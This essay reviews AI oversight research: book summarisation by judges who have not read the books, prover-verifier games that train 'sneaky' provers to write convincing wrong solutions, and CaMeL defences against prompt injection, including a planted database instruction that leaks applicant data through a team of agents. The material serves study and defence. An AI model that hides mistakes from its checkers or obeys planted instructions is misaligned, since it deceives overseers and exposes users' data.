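Ought and the teams that followed it measured how well people judge parts of a task, without training a model on those judgments. Two OpenAI projects trained models to suit judges whose view or understanding of the work was limited, so the cost shows in what the finished models can do. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise books using judgments from people who had not read them. In 2024, it trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check.

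### Summarising a book the judge has not read

A person normally has to read a novel to judge a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* by dividing the task. They describe their method as a form of amplification in which the way of dividing it is fixed in advance.

1. A program cuts the book into passages. The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.
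2. The model summarises each passage. It also sees its own summaries of earlier passages, so it has some idea of the story so far.
3. The program joins the summaries of consecutive passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarises the result.
4. The model keeps summarising summaries until a single one covers the whole book.

People provided training data for each step separately. At first they wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these choices for reinforcement learning. People judged the summary of a passage by comparing it with the passage. For a higher-level summary, they compared it with the lower-level summaries it was made from and did not have to consider what the book contained.

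Wu and colleagues estimate that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read whole books. They also found that a model trained on just the opening passages of books and the first step of joining them summarised whole books about as well as one trained on every level.

The loss was in quality, with the model's summaries scoring far below human-written ones on average. The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), 6 is about the average for a human-written summary.

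One of the books was Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best human summary starts with his youth in Hawaii and follows his marriage and his rise through the Senate. The trained model's best summary starts with his election in 2008 and then lists policies and crises.

### Where the coherence went

Wu and colleagues say that the summaries often read like a list of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. Suppose each round of summarising keeps 90% of what matters in the text it is given. After four rounds about 66% of what mattered in the book is left, even though each judge saw a summary that kept 90%.

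The person judging a step can't always see its mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge who sees only the same passage has no reason to object. The judge at the next level receives a summary that mentions a proposal and has to treat it as true.

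Other information disappears even when every step is accurate. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only when the ending explains it. Resentment may build up through small signs, such as one bitter remark in each of 50 passages. If each summary leaves out its remark for lack of space, the next step receives none of them, though someone reading the book would have noticed the pattern. Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of dividing books might help with some of these problems, but not necessarily all of them.

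The experiment cannot show how much of this loss came from restricting the judges, because the model, like the judges, had not read the rest of the book.

### Models that read the whole book

Current models can read an entire novel at once, so the restriction is no longer necessary for the model. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, and matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Wikipedia's writers left out 22% of chapters. GPT 5.4 left out 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, while several small open models left out more than 40%. The models' figures include summaries they wrote from the title and author alone. Across all nine models, having the text reduced the share of chapters left out from 42% to 27%.

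The models still concentrated more on the ending than people did, especially when given the full text. The study measured which chapters a summary covered, not whether it was accurate or well written.

Having the text does not guarantee that a model will make good use of it. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, both from the full text and from memory. The same two models judged the summaries and were told to pick the more complete one. They usually picked the one written from the text, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* they often preferred the one written from memory. Because they were judging completeness, an invented event might have counted in a summary's favour.

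Neither study had readers rate summaries on Wu's seven-point scale, so the results aren't directly comparable. But GPT 5.4's coverage suggests that leaving out large parts of a book is no longer the main problem for the strongest models.

Researchers still merge summaries when a text is too long for a model. *BooookScore* (2023) found that merging gave more coherent results than repeatedly updating one running summary, but could lose detail. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), Ou and Lapata point out that merging can also amplify details the model has made up. They gave the merging step passages from the original, alongside the summaries or in place of them. With Llama 3.1 models, the best score on almost every automatic measure came from a system that used passages, ahead of both ordinary merging and reading the text in one go (cut to fit the model's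 limit). With the smaller model, replacing the summaries with passages clearly improved agreement with the source, but adding passages to the summaries barely improved it. This suggests that part of the loss in the older method came from cutting the upper levels off from the source. An overseer at an upper level could read passages too, but would have more to read if they were added to the summaries.

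### Checking a summary in pieces

The person judging a model's summary of a book may not have read the book. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether other models can judge such summaries. The researchers collected summaries of long stretches of fiction, half of which contained errors such as a changed name, number or cause, and asked models to identify the sound ones. They also tried a piecewise check, in which a program cut each summary into pieces of 75 characters and found the matching part of the story for each piece. The model accepted the summary only if every piece passed. The table gives the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

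| Model | 64,000 tokens, whole | 64,000 tokens, in pieces | 100,000 tokens, whole | 100,000 tokens, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 83% | 74% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 68% | 51% | 67% | 50% |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes, and 100,000 of them make roughly 75,000 English words. Checking in pieces had little effect on the stronger model's performance but left the weaker model doing no better than guessing. The researchers think this is because more pieces require more decisions and so create more chances to make a mistake, as with Ought's weakest-link rule.

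Each figure comes from only 100 summaries, so the small gains for GPT-5.2 could be chance. The method also cannot detect omissions. A summary that never mentions the growing resentment could pass the check on every piece, because everything it does mention is true.

### Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) restricted what the model could write. Their judges could read the entire problem and solution, whereas Wu's saw little of the book. The paper calls a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any mistake. The researchers began by training a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question several times, and eventually became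 mostly unintelligible.

To prevent this, they trained two models against each other. The verifier is a small model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is a much larger model that writes solutions meant to convince the verifier. It should write correct solutions when it is assigned the role of helpful prover and wrong ones when it is assigned the role of sneaky prover.

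In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and reward it for scoring the right one higher. They then train the prover against that verifier. The prover writes several solutions to a problem, and the reward for each depends on how its score compares with the group's average.

| Solution | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
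|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Correct or wrong, at or below average | −1 | −1 |

The bottom row helps explain why this training lowers accuracy. A helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than the others. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two roles then developed obviously different styles. They suspect the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of looking for mistakes.

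After each round, the sneaky prover's solutions are added to the verifier's training data, so old tricks stop working and the prover has to find new ones. Its mistakes became harder to see. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover's solution gave five times nine as 36. By the third, its solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses 5 instead of Aliya's age.

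### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. They excluded the answers of four people who did no better than chance.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 80% for the model trained only for correctness and about 60% for the checkable one. OpenAI says the checkable model kept half of the correctness-only model's improvement over the starting model, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

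| Model | Problems solved | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | Reliably |
| Trained only for correctness | about 80% | Nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions |
| Trained to be checkable | about 60% | About as well as for the starting model |

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax, a term from an essay by their coauthor Jan Leike. The tax here was about 20 percentage points. In return, people could still judge the solutions as well as they could at the start, even though the training used no human judgments of clarity.

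An earlier pilot with ten people suggested that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch as the rounds went on. Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

Training worked when the verifier had been trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not get better at resisting it. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause of these failures. They also suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If they are right about very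 weak verifiers, legible writing can help limited overseers only above some minimum level of ability.

The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on which solutions are correct. Without those answers, a prover can be rewarded only for convincing the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this, they could continue each round until the prover got more than 80% of its training problems wrong. The method also needs a subject in which people can put their reasons into words. Kirchner and colleagues give recognising a face as an example where people cannot, which is the problem of tacit knowledge again.

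The 20-point figure may overstate the accuracy lost by training for checkability. The researchers could have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but still readable. The checkable model also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. People rarely do this, since rough notes that help solve a problem can be useless to anyone else.

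Later evidence supports the idea that the two purposes conflict. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of written reasoning for training models. Reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 improved accuracy the most, but people found it the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read. People found reasoning generated by a fixed algorithm the easiest to follow, and it improved accuracy the least.

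### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They train the solver only for correct answers and then keep it fixed. A translator receives the problem and the solver's solution and writes a version that a small verifier can check.

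This required Kim and Lee to change what counts as checkable. In Kirchner's definition, the prover must always be right, the verifier must accept its solutions, and no similar prover may get a wrong solution accepted. Kim and Lee dropped the first requirement, so a system that makes mistakes can still be checkable if the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects its wrong ones. The translator must give the same final answer as the solver, which they call being faithful. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer so that it can avoid it, tries to make wrong answers convincing.

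They used much smaller models than OpenAI had, and tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator changed the final answer in only 0.2% of cases, so it preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. By this measure, the accuracy loss fell from about 35 points to 0.1, or one test question.

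In that comparison, Kim and Lee's ordinary prover had no room to reason before it began writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. They report that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they ran no tests with people, so they did not measure whether anyone could judge the translations more accurately. They have shown that a system can rewrite its solutions without losing accuracy, but it is still unknown whether the rewritten solutions are as legible as Kirchner's. The system also has to write everything twice, which makes it more expensive to use.

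The translator also rewrites wrong answers, which made up about 440 of the 1,024. Its reward somewhat encourages making them convincing. When the solver is wrong, a version that is more convincing than average loses points, but with four versions to compare, this penalty is always smaller than the flat two-point penalty for being at or below average. The translator therefore does best with a version slightly more convincing than the rest, and the system relies on the verifier to reject that version.

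### What the translation can leave out

A translation can be faithful in Kim and Lee's sense without containing anything true about how the solver reached its answer. This is often harmless in mathematics, because a complete and correct proof establishes the answer however the solver found it. For example, if the solver guessed that the father is 45, the translator can still prove it by working out the ages correctly.

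The difference matters for advice. Suppose a solver has to recommend one of two suppliers and picks one because the firm's name came up often in its training data. The translator, which has to defend that choice, writes that the firm delivers quickly and charges little for repairs. A checker can confirm both claims, but cannot discover that the solver would have picked the firm regardless of them, or that the translation omits information the solver had about the rival's better guarantee. A translation made of true statements could also hide a harmful aim behind the solver's choice.

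Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction. Explaining a model means describing its actual reasoning, whether good or bad, while a legible solution only lets the reader check the result. They add that training a model's own reasoning to satisfy a checker might teach it to hide its intentions. Separating the translator from the solver avoids that pressure, and people could still inspect the solver's original text, but training for correctness tends to make that text unreadable.

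### Limits on reading and limits on writing

The models in the two projects lose ability for different reasons because the restriction is in different places. In the book experiment, the training signal could not reward a summary for including information the judge had no way of knowing. Recovering that ability requires someone to give the judge the missing information. The checkable prover was less accurate because of the form in which it had to write, so a second text was enough to recover its accuracy.

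Christiano's way of protecting an overseer depends on limiting how much the overseer reads. A person who reads a translated solution reads all of it, and training has selected that text to convince a judge. Christiano's measure of complexity treats this kind of selection as dangerous. When Kirchner's team trained new sneaky provers against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, some still found wrong solutions that fooled it until the fourth round.

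A low-bandwidth overseer would need someone to cut the translation into pieces, which would bring back the problems of the book experiment. In the sneaky solution about Shawna's father, one judge could approve "3 × 5 = 15" and another "5 × 15 = 75". Only someone who sees the first multiplication together with Aliya's age can spot the error, so whoever divides the solution has to know that those two facts belong in the same question.

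## What happens when machines do the dividing

Much of the extra work in Ought's experiments was reading notes, waiting for other participants and thinking up subquestions. Language models can divide a question in seconds and answer thousands of parts at once, so dividing takes much less human effort. But a model may still divide the question into the wrong parts, and each copy still lacks the information given to the other copies.

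### Answering subquestions separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early comparison in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They had a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before it answers. With decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers those first. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it first answers subquestions about when each band formed. The model either wrote and answered the subquestions in one context, where it could see everything written so far, or answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question.

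The team tested whether the model's written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. In another, they suggested a wrong answer in the user's message and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
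|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Accuracy was about four points lower with separate contexts than with chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, then repeated it when it got no useful answer.

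When the user suggested a wrong answer, the order reversed. Subtracting the losses leaves accuracy at about 73% for separate contexts and 65% for chain of thought. The copies that answered the subquestions never saw the suggestion, so it could not sway them. Small queries are supposed to give an overseer a stronger form of this protection. Writing subquestions in a single context gave no such protection, so the benefit came from hiding the suggestion, not from the question-and-answer format. The model still read the suggestion when it divided the question and combined the answers, which probably explains the remaining loss.

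### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as far as possible. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

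The team's system, MAKER, gives every move to fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

1. A copy receives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both are signs that the copy has become confused.
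3. Copies keep answering the same question until one reply is *k* votes ahead of every other. The system then hands the new position to the copies responsible for the next move.

Suppose a copy gives the right reply with probability *p*, and every wrong reply is the same, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the right reply wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 0.99, a system without voting makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces mistakes to about one in a million moves. The puzzle has slightly more than a million moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. A lead of four reduces mistakes to about one in 96 million moves and raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99%, but requires about a third more replies.

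In the real run, copies that gave replies of normal length were wrong only about once in a thousand times. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of success. The team used that lead, and the system made every move correctly.

The voting works because the subtasks are small. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each move, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 tries, and two copies would hardly ever produce the same correct sequence. When each copy makes only one move, the system can compare replies exactly and correct a mistake before later moves build on it, whereas a wrong line of code survived Ought's 41-person chain.

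The formula also assumes that copies make mistakes independently. When Meyerson and colleagues tried 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves produced repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect replies helped, because replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time and suspect replies tended to contain the same mistakes. If a step is so hard that *p* falls below one half, voting lowers accuracy. With *p* at 0.4, the right reply gets three votes ahead first only 23% of the time. Voting also doesn't protect against an attack, since every copy reads the same input.

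Meyerson and colleagues gave every copy of the model a strategy known to solve the puzzle, so none had to work out how to divide it or judge whether the plan made sense. They designed the experiment to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they say it is an open question whether there are important problems that cannot feasibly be divided this finely. They have begun testing a version in which models also propose and vote on ways to divide a task. It gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that task also has a well-known procedure.

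Most tasks do not come with such a procedure. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of these methods by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), describes two options for designers. Steps written by people give consistent results but cannot adapt to an unusual input. A model can choose steps to suit the question, but it may leave out a necessary one or add irrelevant ones.

### When a team beats a single agent

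Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how well models perform when they both divide the work and do it. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In the first kind of team, a coordinator assigned the work. In the second, members discussed it with each other. The third combined a coordinator with discussion, and in the fourth, members worked separately and their results were joined at the end.

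| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Dividing the work greatly improved performance on financial analysis but made it much worse on planning. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the relative change in performance was −0.3%. The "best" column makes teams look better than they would be in practice, because nobody knows in advance which kind will do best. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so the small differences there could be due to chance.

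To assess a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. None needs the others' findings until a coordinator combines the results. In the Minecraft tasks, each action changes what the next one should be. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

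The team estimates that a divided system needs between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams of agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use kept rising as the teams grew.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is a rough guide, since their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. If the pattern holds, dividing the work will help on fewer tasks as single models improve. Developers would then need another reason to divide it, such as security.

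### Reading long inputs in pieces

Dividing can also help when an input is too long for one model to handle well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps the input outside the main model. The main model receives only the input's length, its beginning and a way to access the rest. It then writes a program that cuts the input up, sends the pieces to other models with questions about them, and combines the replies.

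This closely resembles the pointers in meta-execution, but it does not provide security. The main model can print and read passages, and nothing stops a helper from returning dangerous text.

The gains were largest when the answer depended on nearly every part of the input. On one test, a model had to compare the entries in a list and report the pairs that met some condition. The list was 32,000 tokens long, well within what GPT-5 can read at once, but GPT-5 scored only 0.1 out of 100 on its own. With the system, using the smaller GPT-5-mini to read the pieces, it scored 58.0 at about twice the cost. When the helpers could divide their own pieces further, to a depth of three levels, the score rose to 76.0. On a test that required labelling and counting entries, the system raised the score from 44.0 to 56.0 at about three times the cost.

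More dividing did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, rose from 36.0 to 48.0 on the counting test with one level of helpers but fell to 26.0 with two. It often made mistakes in its programs, and each extra level added more programs where it could make them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on hard reasoning problems made of many connected parts. They ran it once with general instructions and once with hints about how to divide the problems.

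| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Dividing without hints | Dividing with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Without hints, the model lost about three-quarters of its ability in mathematics and computer science, but with hints it did better than before in every subject. The same model answered the parts both times, so the loss came mostly from how it had divided the problems. Some of the gain in logic and chess may have come simply from being able to run programs.

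The hints, like the strategy in MAKER, came from people who knew how the problems fitted together. But models can learn some of this skill. After training on 1,000 examples of dividing problems, a small model improved by a median of 28% on four tests from unrelated subjects. Training on examples can pass on skills that nobody can put into words, which partly answers Wei Dai's objection about tacit knowledge. Somebody still has to produce good examples, and here they came from a larger model with no restrictions on what it could read.

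### A planner that never reads untrusted text

None of these systems had to resist an attacker. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which restricts what a model can see specifically to protect AI agents against prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides an instruction in an email or web page, and an agent that reads the text obeys it. Of the attacks that agents face in everyday use, prompt injection is the most similar to an attack on an overseer.

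CaMeL splits the agent into two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a summary, but it cannot use any tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. The planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result, but the planner never sees the notes itself. If the notes contain an instruction to send the company's accounts to a stranger, the program has no step for doing so.

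An instruction in the notes could still make the summary false or change an address that the program takes from the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of capability on 112 multi-agent tasks concerning industrial equipment. Protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points.

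Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that reads a message and finds it needs another document can fetch it, but CaMeL's planner can do so only if its plan already allowed for that. In other cases, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program carried on because the planner, which would have recognised the problem, never saw the reply. The researchers also had to describe exactly what each tool returns, since the planner must write code to handle results it will never see.

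Other tests found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attempted injections in a standard test but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own defence, which lets the agent see each result before choosing its next action, completed 59. Adapting CaMeL to the test may have hurt its score, but *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lighter defences, because its planner has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent picks a tool.

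The Kairos system lost little capability in ordinary use. On a different set of open-ended tasks, it reduced successful injections from 37.8% to 1.7%, while success on harmless tasks fell only from 53.3% to 51.7%. During attempted injections, however, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without the defence. If results like these hold up, developers will have little reason to accept CaMeL's larger loss unless they need its stronger guarantee.

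### Secure members and an insecure team

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested whether a team of agents is secure when each agent is individually secure. They built a team with one agent to search a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate, and protected each with CaMeL. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside address as well.

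The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data, so it had no effect on them. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treats any request as trusted, so it followed the instruction. Langlois had warned of the same danger in meta-execution. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every team of two or more such agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted text.

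Their remedy is to send requests and data separately. The coordinator asks the messaging agent to send "the provided content" and attaches the summary in a form that the agent's planner cannot read. This makes the team work more like meta-execution. The separation lowered success on the equipment tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The table shows how often injections succeeded in a separate test with 949 attempts for each model and level of protection.

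| Model | No protection | Each agent protected | Requests and data also separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models lost the least from the restriction on the equipment tasks, but they also gained the least security, because they resisted nearly all of the test's injections without it. This does not show that they are safe in general, because the test's injections were fixed in advance and a large public competition found injections that worked on every leading model. CaMeL's design is valuable because it should also stop injections nobody has thought of yet.

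### Using a computer without seeing the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL seems least suited to these agents because they normally look at the screen before every click. In this version, the planner never sees the screen. It writes one long program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. The program then queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen. The programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in CaMeL's usual tests, and around half of each program never runs.

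They report that this keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected system completed 62 of them when the best of five attempts counted, but only 31, or 28%, on its first attempt. In practice, somebody would have to recognise which of the five attempts had worked. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the protected system, because it leaves out any tasks that only the protected system could do.

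UI-TARS, a small open model, had a much smaller loss. It completed 60 of 339 tasks without protection. With protection, and with help from a much more capable planner, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. The better the planner predicted what could happen, the more tasks the system completed. Protection also nearly doubled token use.

The planner's program limits the agent to certain actions, but an attacker can still influence which of them it takes. Someone who controls part of the screen can mislead the quarantined model about what the screen shows, and so affect which branch of the program runs. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the quarantined model's answers with a second model and against the web page's code, and found ways around both checks.

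### From models to human overseers

CaMeL's guarantee covers what an agent does, not whether its answers are true. If a misleading document causes the quarantined model to produce a false summary, the planner stays safe but passes the summary on. That may be acceptable for an assistant that sends emails. In secure querying, the answers train the next model, so a false answer does harm even if it triggers no forbidden action. A person in the planner's position would be kept away from dangerous text but would contribute nothing to judging it. To judge it, they would have to take the quarantined model's position and read the text.

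CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, and its planner reads the request in full. A low-bandwidth overseer's limit applies to the request too, so the overseer would have to plan without knowing everything the user asked for.

The extra work would also be a far greater burden for people. MAKER needed at least three replies for each move, or more than three million in all. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 queries a year, one person would need about 16 years to give that many replies. Trained copies would have to do nearly all of this work, as Christiano intends.

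All the models in these experiments had also learned from whole books, conversations and programs before the experiments restricted their input. GPT-5-mini can label an entry in a list without access to the rest because it learned in training what such entries usually mean. The experiments measure how much ability such a model loses when it works on a task in pieces. The loss ranges from almost none to most of its ability, depending on the task. A model trained only on the answers of low-bandwidth overseers would have to acquire that background knowledge in pieces too, and nobody has tried to train one.
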